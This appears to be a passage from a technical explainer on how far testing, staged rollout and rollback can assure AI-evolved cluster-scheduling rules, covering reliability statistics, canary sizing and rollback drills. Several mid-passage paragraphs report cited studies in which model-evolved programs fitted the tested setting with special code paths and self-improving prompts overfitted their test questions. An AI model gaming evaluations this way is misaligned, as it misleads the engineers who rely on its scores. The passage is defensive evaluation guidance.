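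A second simulator is a better check on the choice between heuristics than a second AI model. Different engineers should build it, preferably from different measurements, and the winning heuristic should beat the old one in both. A second simulator with a realistic network could have corrected the wrong ranking in the SIRIS network example. Two simulators that replay the same recordings would still share any bias in those recordings.

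Operators can also measure how often two reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose engineers plant 200 faults in a set of rules and the first reviewer misses 20. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would catch about 18 of those 20 if its misses were independent of the first's, but only about nine if the correlation between their misses were 0.5. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the overlap on real faults could be larger.

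## How much testing before release can prove

Tests run a rule and record what it does, so they can reveal faults that reviewers, whether people or AI models, missed when reading the code. But even a long test without a failure supports only a modest claim about how the rule will behave in the future, and engineers can calculate how strong that claim can be.

### Three divided by the hours of testing

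Suppose a program fails at random, at an average rate of *λ* failures an hour that never changes. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is exp(−*λT*), where exp is the exponential function. The higher the rate, the less likely a failure-free run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of such a run has fallen to 5%:

exp(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*

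A program with a higher failure rate than this would pass the test less than one time in 20. The table shows how much failure-free testing it takes to rule out various failure rates.

| Failure rate to rule out | Testing needed | Time with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 hours | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million hours | 342 years |
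| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*T*, so ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 hours would then take about 47,000 hours of testing. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a different program, and strictly speaking the count of test hours starts again.

For a cluster scheduler, one failure in 10,000 hours means one about every 14 months, which an operator with a quick rollback might accept. But the operator must first define what counts as a failure, such as a crash or a job that waits more than an hour while suitable machines stand idle. A rule that strands 1% more memory than the old one never fails in this sense, so the 3/*T* limit doesn't cover it.

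A simulator can shorten the wait. If it replays jobs 100 times faster than they arrived, 30,000 simulated hours take 12.5 days. But the recordings must differ, because a scoring function with no random element makes the same choices each time it is given the same week of jobs. Replaying that week 179 times fills 30,000 hours but provides only one week of evidence. Recordings of about nine weeks from each of 20 clusters would be much better, although any error in the simulator would still affect all the replays.

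### Why a billion hours is out of reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

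Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for ways around the problem. One was to track how a program's failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs, and extrapolate from the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% after programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

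Another way was to run three separately written programs and take the majority output. If each failed once in 10,000 hours and their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose two of them failed together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. This is a realistic worry, because Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

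Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program with a clean record is likely to keep it. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. To represent an engineer who knows nothing about the program, they gave every rate the same weight. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability density of the rate *λ* is *T* exp(−*λT*). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all these rates gives

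chance of surviving *t* more hours = *T*/(*T* + *t*)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for that long again, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. After 30,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving 10,000 more is 75%, but an engineer can be 99% sure of only the next 303 hours, which is less than two weeks.

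Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting assumption is unrealistic, since it treats a million failures an hour as just as likely as one. It still gives the same result as the simpler calculation, a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*T*. Other ways of representing ignorance would change the numbers somewhat, but not enough for a few years of testing to provide evidence about a billion hours.

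### What earlier evidence can add

One reply to both papers is that engineers can also use what they usually know about a program before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much the engineers would need to know. In one of their examples, a program must have at least an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the engineers can test it for only 1,000. After a test with no failures, the engineers reach that target only if they already believed the chance was 46%, so nearly all their confidence comes from the prior belief.

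A good record with similar programs can strengthen such belief, but only slowly. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its uses and engineers began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An operator who has installed ten evolved heuristics without trouble could give the eleventh about a 92% chance of working. This assumes that the eleventh resembles the others, but an evolved caching rule and an evolved power-grid rule may have little in common beyond the search software that produced them.

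Engineers also find it hard to say exactly how likely they think each possible failure rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them only for the few beliefs that they can defend, and then works out the worst result that those beliefs allow. For example, let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a program has no faults. Let *u* be the chance that a faulty version would get through *T* hours anyway. After a clean run of *T* hours,

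chance of surviving another *T* = (*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*²) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*)

If *u* is close to 0, the test would almost certainly have exposed a faulty program, so this one is probably sound. If *u* is close to 1, any fault is so rare that it will probably stay hidden for another *T* hours too. The chance of another clean run is lowest at a value of *u* in between, where it is 2√*p*/(1 + √*p*). This minimum is zero when *p* is zero. An engineer who was 50% sure that the program had no faults can count on at least an 83% chance of another clean run, and one who was 90% sure can count on at least 97%.

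This is a simple case of a general result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). The paper also shows how many more tests are needed under more cautious assumptions. To be 99% sure that a program would handle its next 46 requests, an engineer who gave every failure probability equal weight would need 4,602 successful tests, while one who could defend only a rough outline of the same beliefs would need 46,861. A single failure proves that the program has a fault, and the guarantee drops to zero unless the engineer has separate grounds for thinking that even a faulty version would seldom fail.

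The value of *p* should depend on the code. After reading the seven-line Borg function and making sure it handles jobs that request no memory, an engineer could be nearly certain that it will never crash or loop forever. The same confidence would be much harder to defend for a 400-line program that manages its own memory. Reading either program gives no comparable assurance that it will place jobs well. Because *p* describes one program, it does not carry over to the replacement that next month's search produces.

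Proof can justify a high *p* for a precisely stated property. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that life-critical computing needs formal mathematical methods and that engineers must design systems to suit them. Butler and two colleagues had followed that approach in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform* (1991), choosing techniques that mathematics can fully describe over more powerful ones that engineers can only simulate and test. An AI search that rewards only performance favors the more powerful techniques. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that this description may omit something important. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), they complained that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

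A less demanding approach is to start with a claim about a shorter period and fewer aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime after perhaps 1,000 test flights. Those tests cannot support a claim about the whole lifetime, but together with other assurance they may support a claim about the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for a claim about the next six months with more aircraft. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that applies the same idea to self-driving cars that a company puts on the road in stages.

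Test evidence from an old setting can add only limited confidence about a new one. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean test scenarios in the new setting give 84% confidence that a system meets a reliability target. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this to 90%, and more scenarios from the old setting would hardly help. An operator who moves a scheduling rule to a new kind of cluster should expect a similar limit on how much confidence the old cluster's results can add.

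### Ten thousand machines for three hours

An operator with a large fleet could try to reach the 30,000 hours by running the new code on 10,000 machines for three hours. The formula is valid for this test if each machine fails independently and at a constant rate. That may be roughly true of a caching rule with a bug that only a very unusual request can trigger, because such requests reach different servers at different times.

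Even then, the run can miss faults that matter to a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. The three-hour trial amounts to 3.4 machine-years, so the chance that it triggers a given fault of this kind is less than one in 1,000. Once the code runs on all 10,000 machines, the same fault will cause an error about twice a year.

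Many faults do not occur independently on each machine. Every machine in the trial runs the same code during the same three hours. A trial from nine until noon misses the evening peak, the end-of-month billing run and February 29. If the code leaks memory so slowly that it takes 40 hours to fill a machine's memory, none of the 10,000 machines will run out during the trial. A counter that stores milliseconds in a signed 32-bit number overflows after almost 25 days, and machines that started at the same time would all overflow at the same time. The chance of seeing these faults is zero during the trial and close to certain later, so they have no constant hourly rate.

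Even the count of 30,000 may be wrong for a scheduler. If one scheduler places the jobs for all 10,000 machines, the trial has tested one running copy for three hours. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then one failure an hour.

The formula for correlated judges gives a rough estimate of how much information the trial provides in less extreme cases. With a correlation of only 0.01 between machines, 10,000 of them provide about as much information as 99 independent ones, or 297 hours of testing. The operator could instead run 42 machines for 30 days, also about 30,000 machine-hours. That trial would include every hour of the day, every day of the week and probably the end of a month, but fewer kinds of hardware.

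When test results may be correlated, a long run of successes can be less convincing than a shorter one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an engineer who starts out 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses but suspects that its test results are correlated. As the program passes more tests, the engineer's worst-case confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses rises and then falls. A very long run of successes may mean that the tests are too easy, or that the software checking the answers misses failures. If the engineer thinks the program may have no faults, this worst-case confidence levels off instead. For an engineer who is 70% confident that the program has no faults and puts a 10% chance on correlated results, it would never exceed 87.5%.

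Fast simulation makes this problem more important. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very extensive testing practical, and that the main doubt was now whether the test software could be trusted. The caching simulator accepted whatever a heuristic reported about its own memory without checking it. An evaluator with the same flaw would produce a billion clean results from a billion replayed placements, even if those reports were false.

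### Why the winning score is too high

The calculations so far assume one program, chosen before the test, but AI search tests hundreds and keeps the best. Suppose 1,000 bad candidates all fail at the rate that a test is meant to rule out with 95% confidence. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so about 50 will pass without a failure. If the engineers pick one of those 50, its clean record is almost no evidence of its quality.

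Performance scores have the same weakness. A simulator may give a candidate the same score every time, but that score would be a little higher or lower if the engineers had recorded different weeks of jobs. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and that 1,000 candidates are all really just as good as the old rule. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 1,000 scores will be on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to be 0.3 × 3.24, or about 1 point, better than the old rule. For comparison, Google reported a 0.7% gain from its Borg function, and checked that gain on unseen workloads and again after release.

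Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for searches in which some candidates really are better. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and *e* that of the errors. On average, the winner's true advantage over the other candidates is

*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

of its measured advantage. If *s* and *e* are both 0.3 points, the best of 1,000 candidates will appear to be about 1.4 points above average, and half of that will be real. Evolved candidates also resemble each other and run on the same recordings, so they share some of their errors. In Hu and Tang's searches, about half of the error variance was shared, which would reduce the false gain of 1 point to about 0.7.

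Hu and Tang experimented with language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models used 16 test questions to choose between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions they had not used. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment, a prompt-improving program called GEPA chose versions that gained an average of 6.2 points on its 16 questions but were really 0.9 points worse. Hu and Tang did not test code, so the gaps may differ in size for heuristics, but the cause is present whenever a search keeps the highest of many noisy scores.

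The remedy is to score the winner again on recordings that were not used in the search. In the example with no true gains, the expected result falls from 1 point to zero, because the new errors are independent of the ones that made the candidate win. A single result can still be wrong by about 0.3 points. If the operator installs the rule only when it gains more than 0.6 points on the fresh recordings, a useless rule will pass about 2% of the time. Using four times as many independent recordings would halve the error. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

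Fresh recordings give an unbiased test only if nobody has used them to choose a rule. If engineers score ten finalists on them and install the best, a false gain of about 0.46 points returns. It therefore helps to keep one set of held-out workloads for comparing finalists and another for scoring the chosen rule once. If that rule fails, the engineers need new recordings before they try another, or the final test will gradually become part of the search.

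Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, calculated how quickly a test can become unreliable through repeated use. If a search runs for ten rounds and the only feedback is whether each candidate beat the last, engineers would need about 530 independent test cases to guarantee that the winner's score is accurate to within a tenth of the scoring range. If the feedback also includes detailed measurements, they would need about 67,000. These figures assume the worst possible search, so ordinary searches probably need fewer cases, but Gallego's own searches used only about three per task.

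New recordings must also differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Gallego had three language models evolve programs for Apple graphics chips, then ran the winners on a problem size or type of data that the search had not used. Of the 53 programs that beat the original during the search, 16 did not beat it on the new case. One, written by Claude Opus 4.7, had a special path for the setting used in every test and ran 8.1 times as fast as the original there, but 0.9 times as fast elsewhere. Another had no special path that a reader could spot, yet its speed fell from 2.1 times the original's to 0.34 times. Both programs still gave correct answers, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone.

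Three of Gallego's task descriptions named the held-out case by mistake, and models wrote special code paths for it. When Gallego removed the names, those paths disappeared. These were single searches on one kind of chip, so the failure rate of 30% is only a rough guide. For a scheduler, the results suggest keeping the final recordings out of every prompt and taking some of them from clusters with different machines and daily patterns. Another week of recordings from the same cluster would correct for a lucky score but might not reveal a rule that suits only that cluster.

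### What each kind of test can find

Engineers can test a scheduling rule in several ways before it places a live job. The table uses the seven-line function and the penalty for recently started jobs, *r*, from the earlier examples.

| Method | What engineers do | Fault it can expose | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Check chosen cases against expected results | The job goes to machine A when it should go to B | A job that requests no memory, if nobody thought of it |
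| Property-based tests | Generate many valid cases and check a stated rule | A score that is not a finite number | Wasteful placements that break no stated rule |
| Fuzzing | Supply random or malformed data and look for crashes | A crash when a machine reports negative free memory | Stranded CPUs |
| Trace replay | Simulate recorded jobs | More stranded capacity than under the old rule | Kinds of load that the recordings lack |
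| Stress tests | Create extreme load | Jobs piling onto one machine after a mass restart | A small loss of capacity on ordinary days |
| Shadow running | Let the new rule score live jobs while the old rule places them | Live data that the new rule cannot handle | The effects of the new rule's own placements |

A job that requests no memory shows why tests that take little effort are worth running. It makes the scheduler divide by zero, which stops the program in some programming languages. In others, the result is infinity, so every machine gets a score of minus infinity and the choice depends on how the scheduler breaks ties. A unit test finds this only if an engineer writes that case, while a property-based test can generate it. The scheduler has already excluded machines that are too small, so *m*, the share of free memory a job would take, must lie between 0 and 1. Checking this rule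 would also expose a mix-up between megabytes and gigabytes.

Fuzzing can find little in seven lines of arithmetic. It is more useful for long evolved programs that manage memory, especially if the fuzzer can call every function in an unusual order. Such a test could have exposed the double-free bug in the caching experiments. But a fuzzer needs a clear sign of failure, such as a crash, so it would miss an inefficient placement.

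Trace replay is the only method in the table that directly estimates how much capacity the rule will save. The search also uses trace replay, so engineers should test the rule on fresh recordings. Even fresh recordings only show how long each job took on the machine that the old rule chose. If the new rule puts two demanding jobs on the same machine, both may run more slowly than they did in the recording, and a simulator that copies the old running times will not show the slowdown.

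Stress tests cover events that recordings rarely contain. Engineers could restart 5,000 jobs at once to see what happens when the scheduler updates *r* only every ten seconds. The test must include the real code that updates *r*, because a simulator that updates it immediately would hide the pile-up. A stress test can show that something can go wrong, but not how often it will. Littlewood and Strigini regarded stress testing more as a way to find bugs than to measure reliability, partly because nobody knows how to convert an hour of extreme load into hours of normal use.

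Shadow running uses today's jobs and machines, so it can reveal strange data, slow calculations and slow memory leaks without putting any job at risk. A month-long run also covers anything tied to particular days of that month. But the old rule still decides where jobs go. Suppose the new rule would send a job to machine B, but the old rule sends it to A. When the next job arrives, B is emptier than it would be if the new rule were in charge, so the new rule may choose B again and again. Engineers could mistake these repeated choices for a pile-up, or they could miss a real pile-up that only the new rule's placements would cause. They can check by letting the new rule place real jobs on a small part of the live system, although they must calculate separately how large that part needs to be.

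## What staged rollout and rollback can catch

The necessary size of a live trial depends on what engineers want to detect. A rule that crashes the scheduler will usually crash it within minutes on a single cluster. Confirming a gain of less than 1% can take hundreds of clusters, and a fault triggered only by a rare event may go undetected in any trial an operator would be willing to run. Operators depend on rollback for the faults a trial misses, but rollback can also fail.

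### From one machine to every region

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, releases most changes with nobody watching. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, AWS (2021) said that a colleague must approve each change, and after that no engineer normally looks at the code again before it goes live. Software takes the change through several test environments and then the stages in the table.

| Stage | Where the change goes | Typical minimum wait afterwards |
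|---|---|---|
| One machine | At most 10% of the requests in a region or zone | 1 hour |
| First region | A region with little traffic, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Second region | A busy region, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Later groups | For example 3 regions at once, then 12, then the rest | 2 to 4 hours each |

The new code goes to the quiet region first to limit the harm, then to the busy one because its customers are likely to use every part of it. The whole release takes four or five business days. Some waits also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain type, because an hour without traffic doesn't test the code. Releases don't start at night or on weekends, when a manual repair would take longer.

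If an alarm goes off during a wait, software restores the previous version, often before the engineer on call has started to investigate. The first machine has its own alarm, because its errors would barely change the region's average. Feature flags go through the same stages as code, since a bad setting can do as much damage.

A new scheduling rule needs a larger first step than one machine, because one scheduler places the jobs for a whole cluster. Using a whole cluster as the canary gives a cleaner comparison than letting the old and new rules each place half of a cluster's jobs, since both would draw on the same machines and each would change the choices left for the other. The canary should also run longer, because Google advises running one for at least as long as one unit of work takes. If a cluster's jobs run for three days, a 12-hour canary ends before any job placed by the new rule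 has finished.

Shadow running can come before a staged rollout, but it needs its own limits. Google warns that if the live system and the shadow copy share a cache, the copied requests can make the cache look more effective than it is. *FIRE* (2026) deals with experiments that reach live shared services while engineers are still reviewing the code, before a canary could limit the exposure. A shadow scheduler should therefore have read-only access to the cluster's state and a limit on how often it can query it.

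### How large the canary must be

The next three calculations use illustrative inputs. The first two use the common settings of 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference) and a 5% significance level (the chance of reporting a difference when none exists). These settings contribute a factor of (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

Suppose 0.1% of requests fail under the old version, and engineers want to notice if the new one doubles that to 0.2%. If *p* is the old failure rate and *q* the new one, the number of requests needed in each group is

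*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

which gives about 23,500. On average, the control would have about 24 failures and the canary 47. A canary that handles 100 requests a second gets there in four minutes. Detecting a rise to only 0.11% would take about 1.65 million requests in each group, or four and a half hours. The formula also assumes that requests fail independently. If one bad disk causes a thousand failures at once, the engineers need more data than it suggests.

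Now suppose that an evolved scheduling rule really saves 0.7% of capacity, as Google reported for its Borg function, and that efficiency varies between clusters with a standard deviation of 3%. The number of clusters needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × 7.85 × (3 / 0.7)²

or about 290. Few operators have 580 comparable clusters. With ten in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 3.8%, so a rule that wasted 2% more capacity than the old one would usually pass.

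Engineers can reduce these numbers by measuring how much each cluster changes from its own earlier record. If that reduced the standard deviation to 1%, about 32 clusters per group would be enough. Engineers would still need a control group, because usage also changes over time. Google gives the example of comparing a Monday release with the weekend before it, when people were using the service differently.

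Adding measurements does not make up for watching too few clusters, because each added check can raise a false alarm. If each of a dozen independent checks falsely signaled harm 5% of the time, together they would stop 46% of good releases. Google suggests using at most a dozen measurements, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice. It also suggests starting with clear signs such as crashes while the canary is small, and adding subtler ones as it grows. For a scheduler, crashes and failed placements would suit the first cluster, and stranded capacity would have to be checked at a later stage.

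### What a week of waiting can reveal

Longer bake times help with faults that need a trigger, but only slowly. Suppose a surge of restarts exposes a fault in the scheduling rule, and such surges come at random, 120 days apart on average. The chance of at least one in a seven-day bake is

1 − exp(−7/120) = 5.7%

or about 6%. Twelve hours, the minimum after Amazon's first region, would give 0.4%. A 95% chance would take about 360 days, three times the average gap, for the same reason that 3/*T* limits what a clean test can prove.

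Adding canary clusters helps if surges hit each one independently. With 20 such clusters, the chance of at least one surge during the week is 69%. But if surges hit the whole fleet together, 20 clusters are no better than one. It is more efficient to arrange for a surge during the bake. Engineers can time the bake to include the end of a month, or restart thousands of jobs in a canary cluster while they watch it.

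Experience at Microsoft supports both short and long waits. Gandalf, which monitors releases on the company's Azure cloud, checks for immediate problems in the hour after a change and for slower ones over 30 days. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Gandalf* that most catastrophic problems appear within the first hour. But one update to networking software crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after it arrived, because the installer had skipped the firmware on one version of the hardware. The fault with a 120-day trigger would have a 78% chance of staying hidden for all 30 days.

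### What the large operators' systems catch

Azure had more than 300 releases a day, and nearly half of its clusters received several on the same day, so Gandalf has to work out which change caused a fault. Each fault counts as a vote against the changes that reached the machine before it, and recent changes get more weight. Faults that appeared before a change arrived count in that change's favor. Gandalf then rules out any change it can't link to at least 80% of the machines with the fault.

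Gandalf can still attribute a failure to the wrong change. One faulty update deleted a folder but caused no immediate trouble. When a later update to customers' operating systems needed the folder, Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. The same mistake could happen with an evolved rule that packs a cluster badly, if the trouble starts only when somebody else releases a larger job.

For software on the machines that host customers, Li and colleagues report that 92.4% of Gandalf's alarms were correct and that it caught 100% of bad releases. The 100% means that no bad release caused a high-impact outage, and it ignores any smaller harms that Gandalf missed. For the services that manage those machines, they report that it caught 99.8%, but their counts of 37 correct alarms and two missed problems give 95%. The 99.8% may be the share of all 1,200 or so releases that had no missed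 problem, which would be high even for a poor detector because most releases are harmless.

Gandalf also stopped 99.2% of the releases it flagged as suspicious before they reached full production. This is good evidence that early rollout stages help, since those problems would otherwise have occurred on a larger scale. The figure doesn't cover faulty releases that looked healthy.

Google's canary analysis service compares canaries with controls for hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returns a pass or a fail, usually from at least five minutes of data. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, say its benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been. They estimate that it has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem. They also found noticeably more postmortems in groups that don't use it, though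 those groups may differ in other ways. Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, estimate that canaries could prevent a quarter of all incidents at the navigation company Waze, so the rest would need some other defense.

More recent accounts concentrate on false alarms. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta cut the false-positive rate of its release checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures and largely confirmed the figure. One tool replayed each proposed check against 30 days of past measurements to show its owner which incidents the check would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. The paper gives no matching figure for the share of bad changes that the checks missed, and a check can reach a low false-positive rate by rarely firing.

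Most teams at Meta never changed the default checks, which cover processor and memory use, crashes and errors. These checks are sensible for an ordinary service, but a scheduling team that relied on them would not directly measure stranded capacity or waiting jobs, the two things an evolved rule is most likely to make worse.

People also overrule the alarms. Engineers at Google have ignored a failed canary and released broken software. At Microsoft, a team insisted that the faults Gandalf had found were unrelated to its release and bypassed the stop. When Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage, the team investigated and found that its change had caused them. Google's service also learns what is normal from past releases, so if engineers keep retrying a release that has a real fault, the service eventually treats the fault as normal.

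### Scoring a change before it goes out

Meta also uses a model to predict which changes are likely to cause trouble, and holds those changes back at sensitive times, such as holidays. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested how many past severe incidents such models would have caught. The older model, in use at the time, relied on facts such as the number of files changed and the author's experience. The newer one was a language model that Meta had trained on past changes. The last column multiplies the older model's results by the improvement the paper reports for the newer one.

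| Changes held back | Severe incidents caught, older model | Severe incidents caught, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Holding back a tenth of changes would thus still have let through more than half of the severe incidents. The score helps people decide where to look first, but a low score is weak grounds for skipping the canary. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), an update, illustrates how the score works with the example of catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of changes.

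Meta has grown more willing to rely on the score. Meta (2025) says that during one event in 2024 it released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with "minimal production impact". By 2026, an automated process that includes the score had added more than 331,000 changes to the codebase. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that gap must come from selection, because the process accepts only changes that already look safe. For routine edits by Meta's AI coding tool, each type of task also needs a 60-day record without a production incident.

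Amazon's video service has a similar model. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) report that it caught 78.8% of the changes that had led to incidents, and that 92.6% of its warnings were correct. They tested it on past changes, and a trial alongside live releases is still to come. Code complexity predicted incidents much better than the number of lines changed. An operator who relies on complexity could therefore underestimate the risk of an evolved heuristic, since a seven-line scoring function is simple but decides where every job in a fleet runs. Meta's older model partly accounts for this because its inputs include whether the code belongs to a critical service.

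None of these systems was built for evolved heuristics, but the growth of AI-written code has become a reason to use more canaries. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen cite this growth when they explain why CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, now sends more than 80% of its service releases through a canary.

### What a canary misses in a scheduler

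Some effects appear only when many clusters use the new rule. Suppose 100 clusters send the jobs they cannot place to a shared overflow cluster, which can take 1,000 an hour. Under the old rule, each cluster sends five an hour, or 500 in total. The new rule keeps more machines free for large jobs, so each cluster that uses it sends 15. With five canary clusters, the total rises to 550, which the overflow cluster can handle. With all 100 on the new rule, the total reaches 1,500, and the overflow cluster falls further behind every hour. Engineers can find this kind of problem before they expand the release by multiplying each canary cluster's use of each shared service by the number of clusters in the fleet.

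The same arrangement can make a bad rule look good. If the canary clusters turn away awkward jobs and the control clusters have to run them, waiting times fall in the canary and rise in the control. Both changes make the rule look better, even though they come from pushing jobs onto other clusters. If five clusters push 950 jobs onto the other 95, each of the 95 receives only ten, too few for anyone to notice. Google recommends checking absolute targets as well as the difference between the groups, because a canary can harm its own control. A scheduling team could also assign each job's waiting time to the cluster where the user first submitted the job, even if it ran elsewhere.

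Other harm builds up too slowly for a bake to reveal. Suppose a rule leaves small, unusable gaps on machines, so that stranded capacity grows by 0.1 percentage points a day. After a week the loss is 0.7 points, far too little to detect with ten clusters, but after two months it is 6 points. Losses can also build up across releases if engineers compare each version only with the last. Ten replacements that each lose 1% of capacity would all pass a check that tolerates a 1% loss, but together they would lose nearly 10%. An operator who runs a new search every week could lose that much in under three months.

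Users adapt as well. The Borg function tends to prefer machines where a job takes equal shares of the free CPUs and memory. If teams discover that jobs with certain proportions start sooner, they may ask for memory they don't need, and the function will then place a different mix of jobs from the one it evolved on. This takes weeks of large-scale use, so a canary is too small and too short to cause it. Workloads also shift for unrelated reasons. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly studied canary comparisons in which the data change during the test. The paper covers machine-learning models that operators retrain, but an evolved rule fitted to last month's jobs raises the same problem.

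A long-running control group helps detect slow drift, repeated small losses and some kinds of adaptation. The operator could keep the original rule running on 2% of clusters for a year. If the new rule saves 0.7% of the fleet's capacity, the operator gives up 2% of that saving, or 0.014% of capacity. Two percent of the clusters may be too few to measure a small gain, but they would reveal a difference of several percentage points.

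### When rollback fails

Rolling back code doesn't undo the changes it made to stored data. Suppose an evolved compaction rule for a database comes with a new file format. After a week, a tenth of the files use it, and the old version of the database stops with an error whenever it reads one of them. AWS looks for such problems before release by running one machine with the new code among others with the old. Engineers often release the change in two steps. The first version can read both formats but writes only the old one, and the second begins to write the new one. They can then undo the second step without making any data unreadable.

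Later decisions can also depend on the new rule. If it frees 0.7% of a fleet's capacity, another team may cancel an order for machines or accept more customers. Three months later, engineers could still restore the old rule, but the fleet would no longer have room to run all its jobs under it. Amazon's sample checklist for reviewers includes the question of whether engineers can roll a change back without problems after it goes live, and an answer that was correct at release can be wrong a few months later.

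A serious failure may also impair the tools for rollback. The old version usually travels over the same network and through the same release software as the new one. If a bad rule has set off thousands of restarts, those systems may have no spare capacity. The problem is worse if the rollback program itself runs as a job in the cluster, because the faulty scheduler has to assign it a machine.

Updating or rolling back too many machines at once is risky, because a machine may stop serving requests while it changes versions. Amazon usually changes at most a third of a region's machines at once. Some teams install new code on only 5% of machines at a time but restore the old code on 33% at a time. If each batch took ten minutes, the release would take more than three hours and a full rollback about half an hour.

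Old code also becomes unreliable when nobody runs it. Over a year, engineers may change the units in which the scheduler reports free memory and update only the rule in use. The old function would still run but would give bad results. If searches run weekly, the previous version might be last week's evolved rule, which no one on duty has ever read and which may share the fault that caused the trouble.

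People who understand both rules must still decide whether rollback is the right remedy. An AI model can help them search the records but may not be able to replace their judgment. Palcuie (2026) reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, from experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, that language models were excellent at reading logs but still struggled to distinguish causes from coincidences. Palcuie also discusses how to use them without eroding the staff's own expertise, which matters most when the usual remedy fails.

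### What a rehearsed rollback needs

The operator first has to name the version it would return to. For an evolved rule, this should be a version that has a long record and that people on the team can explain, even if it isn't the most recent. Engineers should run its tests against the current scheduler whenever either changes. Keeping the old rule running on a few clusters is better still, because this confirms every day that it works, and the same clusters also reveal slow drift.

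The team also needs to decide beforehand who may order a rollback without asking permission and what would trigger one, for example twice the usual number of waiting jobs for ten minutes. Software can roll back automatically on clear signals such as crashes. For a slow loss of capacity, a person will probably have to weigh the evidence, and that person needs to know which later decisions depend on the new rule. Keeping a list of those decisions with the rule would save hours of searching.

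A useful rollback drill takes place on a live cluster with real jobs. Engineers switch back to the old rule, check that it places new jobs properly, and deal with the jobs the new rule has already placed. They should repeat the drill with a large backlog, and once with the usual release software switched off to confirm that they can roll back another way. Afterwards they restore the new rule, since that step can fail too.

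The time the drill takes helps determine how large the early stages can be. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to notice a problem, 15 to decide what to do and 30 to restore the old rule, for a total of 55 minutes. Suppose also that the operator can accept losing 0.01% of a month's job placements, which equals 4.3 minutes of the whole fleet's work. If a bad rule stopped every placement in the clusters that used it, an early stage could cover at most 4.3/55, or about 8%, of the fleet. If software made the decision immediately, the limit would rise to about 11%.

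## What outage reports show

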